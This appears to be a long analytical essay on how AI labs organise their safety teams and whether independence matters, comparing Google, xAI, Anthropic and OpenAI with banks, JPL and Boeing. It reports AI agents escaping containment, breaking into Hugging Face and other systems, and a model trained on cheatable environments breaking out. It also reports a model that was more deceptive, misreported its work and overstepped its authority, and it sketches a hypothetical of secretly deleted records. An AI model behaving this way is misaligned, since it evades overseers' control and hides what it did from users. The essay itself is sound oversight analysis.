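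Executives can also change the rules that reviewers apply. In February 2025 Google revised its AI principles, dropping a pledge not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. A reviewer who checked projects against those principles would have lost that basis for objecting, even if they still reported to the same manager.

In early August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped aside as head of DeepMind. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said the mission to build AI responsibly hadn't changed but that the lab must work with "absolute intention and velocity", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that DeepMind was under strain. Later that month, members of the responsibility team objected to their move from DeepMind to global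 affairs, partly because they would see less of what the Gemini developers were building, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (2026).

In one respect the move makes the team more independent, because the executive responsible for delivering Gemini no longer manages the people who test it. But global affairs has to persuade governments to trust Google, so a finding that Gemini could help someone build a weapon would be unwelcome there too. Pichai was chief executive both when Google moved safety staff closer to model development in 2024 and when it moved them away in 2026. Google wanted to go faster both times, so a wish for speed doesn't explain why it chose one structure over the other.

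### xAI and the limits of a safety team under its owner

Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI, led both research and safety until he announced his departure in February 2026, according to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026). Safety staff who worked for him had no separate route to the top of the company. At least 11 engineers and two co-founders said they were leaving that week. Musk called some departures part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns and frustration over Grok's*.

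Former employees gave another explanation. One told The Verge that "Safety is a dead org at xAI" (*What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?*). Ha (2026) reported in *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?* that another said Musk was trying to make Grok, the company's chatbot, "more unhinged". This person said Musk regarded safety measures as a kind of censorship. Musk responded that safety was everyone's job.

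These claims come from two unnamed people, who may have left on bad terms. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, has since made a similar complaint under his own name. He says in a lawsuit that he repeatedly told supervisors xAI was neglecting safety, and that the company fired him in September 2025 before a planned presentation on the subject to its leaders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). No court has yet ruled on his claim.

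Around the end of December 2025, users of X, Musk's social network, began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. According to DevStyler, Grok produced more than a million sexualised images, including some of real women and minors. This happened weeks before the restructuring and Ba's departure, so neither can have caused it. The OECD's *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls* (2026) attributes the images to weakened safety measures, but it is an AI-generated summary that relies on former employees' criticism, so it doesn't independently confirm the cause.

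Governments reacted quickly. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The same month, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X, and the European Commission opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act. X then restricted Grok's ability to edit pictures of real people. DevStyler cites a Reuters headline that attributes the fall in Grok's deepfakes to regulatory pressure.

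A separate safety unit could have found this problem in an afternoon by asking Grok to undress someone in a photograph. If the former employees are right about Musk's views, the unit would then have had the harder task of persuading him, when he thought such restrictions were censorship and could overrule the unit. The regulators didn't need his approval, and they could threaten his company with fines or a ban. Their success supports the view that leaders' priorities matter, but it also shows that people outside the company can change what leaders do.

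### Anthropic moves product engineers to security

Anthropic moved staff in the opposite direction, sending about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed the move on 31 August, a month after Anthropic admitted that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. The transfer was part of a company-wide effort that began in early April, and most teams had finished by early summer, although the timing of the disclosure can make the transfer look like a response to those incidents.

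Anthropic gives three reasons. Its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Employees were using so many autonomous AI agents that the company's existing ways of monitoring access no longer worked well. And it was adding computing infrastructure faster than a security team of fixed size could protect it.

The security team directed the effort, which took priority over research and other work where necessary. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work. If all 150 engineers stayed for two to three months, Anthropic gave up 300 to 450 person-months of product development.

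These arrangements dealt with the conflict in the two-task model, where a reviewer is rewarded for shipping. Most new features were on hold, so the engineers had little to gain from hurrying back to them, and they could return sooner only by finishing the security work. The engineers stayed in product teams, but the company changed what counted as success for them.

In April, Anthropic also imposed a freeze of about a month on changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks it uses to train models. Staff had been creating them faster than the company could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as rewarding models that cheat, and returned them to use only after they were repaired.

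To learn what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the company's public models didn't misbehave to the same degree. The experiment suggests that checking environments is worthwhile. It doesn't measure how much harm the freeze prevented, because an ordinary model trains on a much smaller proportion of flawed tasks.

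Leaders who support safety work can still miss a danger. In its security effort, Anthropic overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations, and mostly checked a sample of the records afterwards. In the incidents it disclosed in July, an outside evaluator's test environment mistakenly had internet access. Anthropic's staff had also sometimes dismissed automated warnings about training environments as false alarms. After the incidents, the company paused outside cyber evaluations and asked evaluators to monitor models in real time.

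The transfer is also limited evidence of leaders' priorities, because security protects Anthropic's models from theft and the company therefore had a commercial reason to pay for it. Its later decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks is better evidence that it would give up speed for safety. Since the engineers weren't safety reviewers, their transfer can't show whether reviewers do better inside or outside product teams.

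### Would another structure have changed the result?

| Company and decision | Documented pressure | Who decided | Would another structure have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: shrinking and closing Ethics and Society | Orders to get OpenAI's models to customers fast | Montgomery, citing Nadella and Scott | It might have saved the team, but probably wouldn't have slowed the launches |
| Google: launching Bard | A "code red" over ChatGPT | Gennai, who says it wasn't solely her decision | Possibly, if reviewers could appeal past the head of their unit |
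| xAI: loosening Grok's safeguards, according to former staff | Musk's wish for speed and, they say, fewer restrictions | Musk, they say | Probably not, if Musk could overrule it |
| Anthropic: putting security ahead of new features | Fear that attackers and AI agents would outrun its defences | The security team, presumably with executives' support | Probably, if someone had been responsible for monitoring outside evaluations |

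Google's launch of Bard is the strongest evidence that determined leaders can override a safety unit wherever it sits in the company. The reviewers worked outside the product group and reported a problem in writing, and the company launched anyway. Microsoft's case shows that one leader's priorities can change. Nadella had been chief executive for years when Ethics and Society reached its peak, so its decline can't be explained by the arrival of a new leader who cared less about ethics. A company that relies on its leaders' good intentions therefore needs those intentions to last through the next race with a competitor.

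Microsoft and Anthropic also provide the best evidence against the claim. The same leaders who closed Ethics and Society kept the Office of Responsible AI, which had a different reporting line. Anthropic's leaders put security first and still left a gap that assigning responsibility more clearly might have closed. Structure may matter most when leaders want safety work to succeed, or at least don't oppose it.

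xAI can't settle the question, because one man set the company's priorities and also controlled its structure. If a leader who doesn't value safety staff gives them little authority and also releases risky products, the weak safety team and the risky products will appear together even if the first has no effect on the second. To separate the two, someone would have to find companies whose leaders have similar priorities but organise their safety staff differently.

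Cases like these may also make leaders look more powerful than they are. Reporters learn about disputes that reach a chief executive, where the reporting line is least likely to matter. Nadella can't have held a strong opinion about most of the nearly 2,500 products and features that Microsoft reviewed in a year. For most of them, a product manager and a reviewer probably settled any disagreement between themselves.

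Suppose a company has 100 disputed launches in a year and its chief executive insists on 5 of them. The reviewers lose those 5 wherever they work. Of the other 95, they get changes to 60 if they belong to a separate unit and 40 if they work for product managers. The reporting line then affects 20 launches, four times as many as the chief executive decided, and newspapers may report none of them. These figures are invented, and embedded reviewers might actually get more launches changed than a separate unit would.

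## Can a safety group inside research still stop a release? OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive, Mia Glaese. Critics of the move said that safety staff inside research would have less power to delay a product. Over the next three months OpenAI paused some of its training, released its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, with restrictions, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. These decisions look like evidence against the critics, but OpenAI made them after its own agents had attacked another company, while legislators and state officials were demanding explanations. To judge how much power the safety staff had, it helps to know who found each problem and who decided what to do about it.

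### Seven changes in 26 months

OpenAI closed a safety group, or gave one a new manager, seven times between May 2024 and July 2026.

| Date | Group | Reported size | Where the people or work went | What happened to its leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | – | Research teams | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | – | Several other teams | Miles Brundage resigned |
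| September 2025 | Model Behavior | About 14 | Post-training research | Joanne Jang started a new research group |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment | Six or seven | Several other teams | Joshua Achiam became chief futurist |
| Spring 2026 | Safety teams | – | Under Mark Chen, the chief research officer | Johannes Heidecke stayed |
| July 2026 | Safety teams | – | Merged with research under Glaese | Heidecke left |
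| End of July 2026 | Preparedness (OpenAI denies disbanding it) | – | Existing teams, by subject | Dylan Scandinaro took a narrower job |

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. This was less than the 20% figure suggests, because the pledge didn't include computing power acquired later. If OpenAI's total had quadrupled a year later, the promised amount would have been 5% of it. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that Superalignment never received the promised amount and that leaders repeatedly turned down its requests.

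Leike said he had "reached a breaking point" after a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, according to Transformer. OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply into its research. That would preserve the team's knowledge only if its members stayed. Transformer counted ten people, excluding administrative and communications staff, who had contributed to the December 2023 announcement of a Superalignment grants programme. Only three still worked at OpenAI the following May. In August, Fortune listed one of those three, Collin Burns, among the people who had left, along with John Schulman, a co-founder.

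The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence. Brundage, who led it, wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (2024) that he wanted to publish more freely and that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready. Because the team's job was to advise, closing it probably took away no formal power over launches.

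The Model Behavior team shaped ChatGPT's personality, including how readily it flatters people. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that Chen wanted this work closer to core model development. A few months before OpenAI moved the team, some of the company's expert testers had said that an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its other tests and trials with users looked good, then withdrew it within days because the model was far too eager to please. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI called the launch a mistake and promised to let such problems block a release even when the metrics looked good.

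According to Platformer, Mission Alignment's main purpose was to promote OpenAI's mission inside and outside the company, though The Next Web calls the team the successor to Superalignment. The team lasted 16 months. Achiam spent even less time in his new job and had left OpenAI by August 2026.

In six of the seven cases, the group's leader left or changed jobs at about the same time. Leike, Sutskever and Brundage resigned before OpenAI announced what would happen to their teams, so the company may have been reacting to their departures rather than following a plan to close the teams. But it could have appointed new leaders. When Heidecke left in July 2026, OpenAI made Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems while it looked for a permanent replacement.

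### Two accounts of Preparedness

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. OpenAI denies this. In both accounts, specialists now divide the work by subject, and Scandinaro no longer runs it as a whole. He had led the team for about five months, since OpenAI hired him from Anthropic in February. The Financial Times hadn't withdrawn its report when The Next Web added OpenAI's denial to its article on 18 August. According to The Next Web, the newspaper also reported that the repeated reshuffles had frustrated staff.

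The new arrangement may make it harder for a warning to reach the chief executive, Sam Altman. Someone who leads work on cyber risk reports to Jain, whose teams report to Glaese, who presumably reports to Chen. If each of the three passed on nine warnings in ten, 73% would reach Altman (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). The real figure could be higher, because staff can also go through OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and advises the company's leaders. But the group also depends on people inside the research organisation for those results.

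### An attack that OpenAI learned about from the victim

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used stolen credentials to look for information they needed for a task, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

OpenAI's safety staff didn't detect the attack. According to the complaint the California Attorney General filed in November, the company says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.

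If that allegation is true, the failure began before the merger could have had much effect. Glaese took over the safety teams in July, the month of the attack, and the earlier signs would have appeared while Heidecke still ran them. But he was already working under Chen by then, so his teams weren't independent of research either.

A veto over launches wouldn't have helped, because OpenAI was still testing the models. A safety group with authority only over releases has no say when the danger arises months earlier. California alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards into the models it releases but deliberately leaves them out or removes them during experiments. Testers do need to see what a model can do without its safeguards, but this makes it more important to contain the tests.

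The Hugging Face attack was the most serious of many incidents. The complaint describes others in which agents got into foreign government health databases and gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. It also says OpenAI admitted to the state losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested the state's case. OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

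The count of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how serious each incident was. An agent that opens a forbidden web page may count the same as one that steals a password. A company that watches its agents more closely will also find more incidents. The state says OpenAI refused to provide details that would show how serious the incidents were.

### The August pause

In early August, OpenAI tested Astra, which it hadn't yet released, and found large improvements in coding and cybersecurity. On the evening of 6 August it concluded that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, and it told the public the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model's cyber capabilities are critical if, roughly, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

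The framework required OpenAI to act on this conclusion. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and slowed the model's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The evaluators hadn't proved that Astra was critical, but once they couldn't rule it out, an executive who wanted to continue at full speed would have had to reject their judgement or break a published rule. The power to classify a model can therefore work like a partial veto, even for people with no formal authority to stop anything.

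These evaluations took place about a week after OpenAI reorganised Preparedness, and they probably relied on many of the same people and tests as before. They support OpenAI's claim that the work continued, but they came too soon to show whether dividing the work by subject made it better or worse.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release (Gonzales, 2026, *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*). It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It attributed the slowdown to both Astra's capabilities and the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later said that it had used the two weeks to isolate its training systems better, control their network connections and expand monitoring, and that it had restarted the large run on 28 August. Much of this is security work to fix weaknesses the attack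 had exposed, so security engineers probably had more influence over when training could resume than anyone who reviews launches.

It is less clear who decided to stop. Altman explained publicly that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Next Web noted on 17 August that the company hadn't said who decided to slow Astra. Under the published framework, the decision belonged to Altman or someone he chose.

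The pause put OpenAI at a disadvantage because its closest competitor, Anthropic, had not promised to slow down too. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its own most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Astra began reaching customers on 3 September, only 27 days after OpenAI's first warning.

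OpenAI also said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. A new version could give evaluators more power, for instance by setting rules for models still in training. It could also raise the threshold at which the company has to slow down. The evaluators' influence comes from that written threshold, so they have a strong interest in who revises it.

### Astra's restricted release

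On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the critical level for cybersecurity. Two days later it released the model to a limited set of organisations, then to paying ChatGPT users. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber capabilities.

This launch shows that a company can release a model with conditions after a dangerous result, instead of cancelling it. Restricting who may use a capability can prevent much of the harm from misuse. It is less useful against a model that takes harmful actions on its own, because a trusted customer can set off such an action by accident.

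OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to launch. Altman told CNBC that Astra represented a "new capability level" and would set off a boom in entrepreneurship and scientific discovery, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Safety staff may have wanted a longer delay and been overruled, or may have designed the restrictions and been satisfied with them. OpenAI hasn't published a record of the discussion, so we can't tell which happened from the release alone.

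### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that safety findings can stop a release. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it had abandoned the October launch after internal tests, a decision first reported by the Wall Street Journal. According to the Journal's account, relayed in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, researchers testing the model found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and tried to use outside tools even when this could be unsafe.

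Jain told the newspaper that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. The report didn't identify the evaluations. The model had improved in other ways, and was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. But Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what work it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) gives the fuller statement.

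The two faults can make each other worse. Suppose a user asks the model to fix a slow database. The model might delete old customer records without authorisation to save space, then report only that the database is faster. The user could restore the records from a backup if he knew about the deletion, but by the time he finds out, the backup may be gone.

OpenAI's own researchers found the problem, and the head of safety explained the decision in public. That is much closer to what supporters of the merger hoped for than what happened in July. However, it is unclear from the reports who made the decision. Jain may have refused to approve the launch, or may have recommended against it and Altman agreed. If it was only a recommendation, stopping another release would depend on Altman agreeing again.

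OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Customers would have used it in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's coding tool, for complicated jobs with little supervision. A coding agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, had added two smaller GPT-6 models the week before, and said more were coming soon. Shelving a model is easier when customers have something else to buy. A harder test of the safety group would be a model that users like but that puts other people at risk, with no replacement ready.

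GPT-5.6 is the best comparison. OpenAI launched it in the week of the merger despite its own warning about the model's behaviour. About eleven weeks later, OpenAI refused to release another model that had become worse in similar ways.

There are at least three explanations. GPT-6.1 Astra may have had more serious faults than GPT-5.6, but OpenAI hasn't published figures that would let outsiders compare them. The merger may have given safety staff more influence, and most of the decisions about GPT-5.6 must have been made before it. Or the Hugging Face attack may have made OpenAI's leaders more cautious. OpenAI's account of the August pause supports the third explanation, because the company said it had strengthened its alignment thresholds after the attack. GPT-6.1 Astra may therefore have failed a test that GPT-5.6 never had to pass. All three explanations could still have contributed.

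The standard may also be lower before release. Jain said OpenAI wants development inside the company to be safe too, but has "an extremely high bar" for models it gives to users. Models kept inside the company can still reach other people's computers, as the ones that attacked Hugging Face did. OpenAI did stop some work on models it wasn't about to release, but again only after an escape. In the week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it halted training of its top models on tasks that involved external tools, after an agent got around its restrictions on internet access.

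### The pressure from outside

Outside pressure on OpenAI was growing before both decisions. By mid-August, House Democrats had written to OpenAI and Anthropic demanding answers about rogue agents, a British regulator was monitoring the problem, and Hugging Face's chief executive wanted a law to make AI companies disclose such attacks. In September, California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena. Forty-two state attorneys general were already investigating OpenAI's advertising, user data and internal policies. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to avoid another scandal.

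| Event in 2026 | Who found the problem | Who explained the response | Pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| July: attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face | OpenAI | The attack itself |
| August: slower work on Astra, pause in training | OpenAI's evaluators, after the attack had exposed weak containment | Altman | The attack and the questions that followed |
| September: restricted release of Astra | OpenAI's evaluators | OpenAI | The same, with a critical classification |
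| September: GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | OpenAI's researchers | Jain | More incidents, California's inquiry and public calls to slow down |

Outsiders and safety staff most likely influenced different parts of these decisions. The attack and its consequences made OpenAI's leaders more willing to accept delays. But they couldn't have learned from a congressional letter that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor. Without the researchers' tests, they would have had no reason to hold back that model in particular.

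There is little public evidence that the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, forced either delay. The committee could have had influence without using that power, because executives may drop a launch they expect it to reject. Outsiders can't tell from the outcome alone whether the committee was ready to stop GPT-6.1 Astra or never discussed the model.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, gave one of the few figures for OpenAI's safety workforce when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He put it at about 200 people. Daniel Kokotajlo's count in August 2024 was about 16, but Kokotajlo included only people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, and the staff may also have grown in the two years between the counts. Kolter's figure suggests that a large safety staff remained after the breakup of several small teams, but it doesn't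 show how many of the 200 can delay a launch.

### Staff who left and staff who were fired

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October, after the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework, which contained the rules behind the August slowdown, but he still thought OpenAI wasn't careful enough. In his essay for The Atlantic, he blamed a culture that "starts with unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. He wanted AI companies to use the safety expertise of other industries and, before building a more capable model, to find ways of knowing how it will behave when nobody is watching.

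Robinson objected in particular to OpenAI's "iterative deployment," in which it releases a system and strengthens its safeguards as problems appear. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, have defended a related idea by comparing AI safeguards to the better roads and seat-belt laws that made cars safer while people kept driving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A safety reviewer who asks for a delay at OpenAI may therefore face colleagues who sincerely believe that releasing the model will make the world safer. OpenAI replied to Robinson that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring during training.

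OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on monitoring its models, days after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It accused them of mishandling sensitive information. In an open letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three said they had acted in good faith and within the company's working norms.

Korbak says OpenAI told him he was being fired for the way he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He says talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI's reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account in Financial Express, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, she had asked the IT department to remove it, and she told the executive immediately when she opened a sensitive message by mistake.

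Balesni was trying to make sure people could still monitor the reasoning of future models. The letter says he kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and had support from executives and board members. If that is accurate, safety staff inside the research organisation could take a concern to the board, but this didn't protect Balesni's job.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, but it didn't publish its evidence. It also agreed with the researchers that monitoring is important. The researchers know only what OpenAI told them about its reasons, so their belief that it fired them for putting safety first is partly a guess.

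Wang wrote that the three weren't the first employees OpenAI had pushed out "under suspicious circumstances", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. In April 2024, when the Superalignment team was still a separate unit, OpenAI reportedly fired two of the team's researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Separation from other research teams doesn't seem to protect safety staff from such disputes. Both cases concern confidentiality rules, which a company has legitimate reasons to enforce but can also use against people it finds troublesome.

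The letter asked OpenAI not to use the dismissals as an excuse to abandon its promise to bring in outside assessors. When OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, it linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. All three researchers objected that the terms would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. METR had asked to study internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, but the first phase doesn't include them. Balesni said that in his last week at the company he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised access like an employee's, and "Nobody had a good answer," he wrote in a post quoted by thezvi.

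The dismissals may affect the next release even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Its researchers caught the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, and they will catch faults in the next model only if they are willing to report what they see. OpenAI hasn't said publicly which rule each of the three broke, so a colleague who wants to show METR a worrying record from a training run can't tell whether she would be fired for it.

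## What banks, aircraft makers and NASA found about independent risk control

AI companies haven't published figures showing whether independent safety reviewers prevent more harm than embedded ones. Older industries have faced the same choice for decades, and some can measure their losses. Banks employ risk officers to restrain traders, and Boeing employs engineers who certify its aircraft on the government's behalf. NASA had its own safety staff when it lost the shuttles Challenger and Columbia.

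### Powerful risk officers and bank losses

The best statistical evidence comes from the financial crisis that began in 2007. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) examined whether banks that gave their risk staff more power were less exposed to large losses. They studied 72 publicly listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

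The economists scored each bank every year from 1994 to 2009 on six measures. Four concerned the chief risk officer, who manages risk across the whole bank: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether he or she was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience, and whether it met more often than average. The economists combined the six into one index using a statistical method called principal component analysis, so they didn't have to decide which mattered most.

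Their main measure was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Across the sample, that fall was 4.7%. The table shows how results differed when the index was one standard deviation higher, which is roughly the gap between an average bank and one that scores higher than five banks in six.

| Result | Years | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|
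| Tail risk, comparing different banks | 1995–2010 | 5.4% lower |
| Tail risk, comparing each bank with itself over time | 1995–2010 | 13.2% lower |
| Tail risk, by the bank's score before the crisis | 2007–2008 | 10.6% lower |
| Profit as a share of assets, by the bank's score before the crisis | 2007–2008 | 89% higher |

The effect on tail risk is modest. A 13.2% reduction means an average bank's shares would fall by about 4.1% on its worst days instead of 4.7%. The figure for profits is much larger, but Ellul and Yerramilli warned readers to be very cautious with the crisis results, which can't account for unmeasured differences between banks.

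Banks with higher scores for risk control had better share returns only in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. A chief executive who strengthened the risk department in 2003 would have waited four years for investors to reward the change.

It is also hard to tell whether strong risk officers made the banks safer. A cautious bank may give its risk officer more power and also take fewer risks, just as an AI company's leader may weaken the safety team and also release risky products. Some evidence is consistent with this explanation. Banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the next decade, and they didn't strengthen it more than other banks.

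Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of a lasting culture, but a bank can also become more cautious. The economists predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, which a change in the bank's own attitude shouldn't affect. Higher predicted scores still went with lower tail risk. The method assumes that what similar banks did was connected to a bank's later risks only through that bank's score. This is debatable because banks of the same size often enter the same businesses. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded only that changing attitudes to risk can't explain the whole result.

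The index also leaves out whether risk staff sit with the traders and whom the chief risk officer reports to, and AI companies and their critics argue most about the equivalent questions for safety staff. When the economists separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight, higher profits in the crisis were associated mainly with the officer's pay, and lower tail risk and fewer bad loans mainly with board oversight. A powerful officer may therefore need directors who understand the subject and meet often. Every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, so having one was not enough to protect a bank.

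### Banks where the risk officer made less difference

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid came closer to testing whether the reporting line matters in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012). Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and profits during the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. This supports having an AI company's head of safety report directly to the board. But boards that ask to hear from the risk officer may be more careful in other ways, which could explain the better results.

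A study by Keys and colleagues (2009), which Ellul and Yerramilli cite, found that borrowers defaulted less often on mortgages from lenders where the risk manager received a larger share of the top executives' total pay.

However, *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), by Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, found that large American banks that appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more of the new, risky derivatives. The study followed 157 banks from 1995 to 2010. It suggests that many of these officers found the new products attractive because they wanted to maximise returns for shareholders, and that traders policed themselves less once somebody else was responsible for risk. Elon Musk has made a similar complaint about safety departments.

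The two results can both be right. Pernell and her colleagues studied whether a bank appointed a risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli mostly measured how much power the officer had. An officer with a title and little power might make traders complacent without restraining them. Banks planning to trade more derivatives may also have hired risk officers to prepare for it, which is consistent with Ellul and Yerramilli's finding that banks with larger derivatives businesses had stronger risk departments.

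### Risk managers who sit with the traders

Kaplan and Mikes (2012) argued in *Managing Risks* that where a company should place its risk staff depends partly on how quickly its risks change. At JP Morgan Private Bank, where one deal can change the bank's exposure in a day, risk managers worked beside the people making investments. They reported both to the private bank's executives and to an independent central risk department.

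One of these risk managers described a typical case. A portfolio manager proposes three trades, and the risk model shows that all three add to the same kind of risk. Nine times out of ten, he said, the portfolio manager hadn't intended this, and the two of them redesigned the trades.

Kaplan and Mikes thought the main danger was that embedded risk managers would "go native" and become "deal makers rather than deal questioners". They relied on the senior risk officer, and ultimately the chief executive, to prevent this. That safeguard is weak if the chief executive is the one most eager for the deal.

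After the article went to press, JP Morgan revealed large trading losses at one of its units, according to an editors' note in Harvard Business Review's *Managing Risks* (2012). A Senate inquiry later put the loss at $6.2 billion or more and found that the unit, the Chief Investment Office, had broken its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. The breaches show that a bank with a high reputation for risk control could set limits and then let a profitable unit exceed them. They don't show that the arrangement Kaplan and Mikes described had failed, because that arrangement was in a different unit, the Private Bank.

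The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds spacecraft for NASA, used outside reviewers instead. A board of independent technical experts challenged each project's engineers once or twice a year, in meetings that one member described as "throwing stones". Kaplan and Mikes thought one or two meetings a year were enough because most of the risks came from known laws of nature and changed slowly.

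The board also decided how much spare money and time each part of a project needed. A simple extension of an earlier mission might need a reserve of 10% to 20%, while a component that nobody had yet made work on Earth might need 50% to 75%. JPL postponed or cancelled projects that couldn't cover their reserves. An AI company could copy this by adding 5 weeks to a 10-week testing plan whenever a model used a new training method. Reviewers would then influence the schedule before the company promised customers a release date, and engineers would have time to fix problems found in testing.

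A frontier model, like a spacecraft, is a long, expensive project with a launch date, but its risks can change from one training checkpoint to the next, much as they do in trading. That is a reason to use both kinds of reviewer. However, Kaplan and Mikes relied on case studies and didn't measure whether either arrangement reduced losses.

### Boeing engineers who work for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve every American airliner design, lets manufacturers do much of the checking. More than 1,000 Boeing employees inspect parts, witness tests and approve designs on the agency's behalf. While they do this work, the law treats them as separate from Boeing and requires them to act independently of the company, but Boeing still pays them. Their position resembles that of an AI safety reviewer embedded in a product team, except that their approvals have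 legal force.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, secrecy by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

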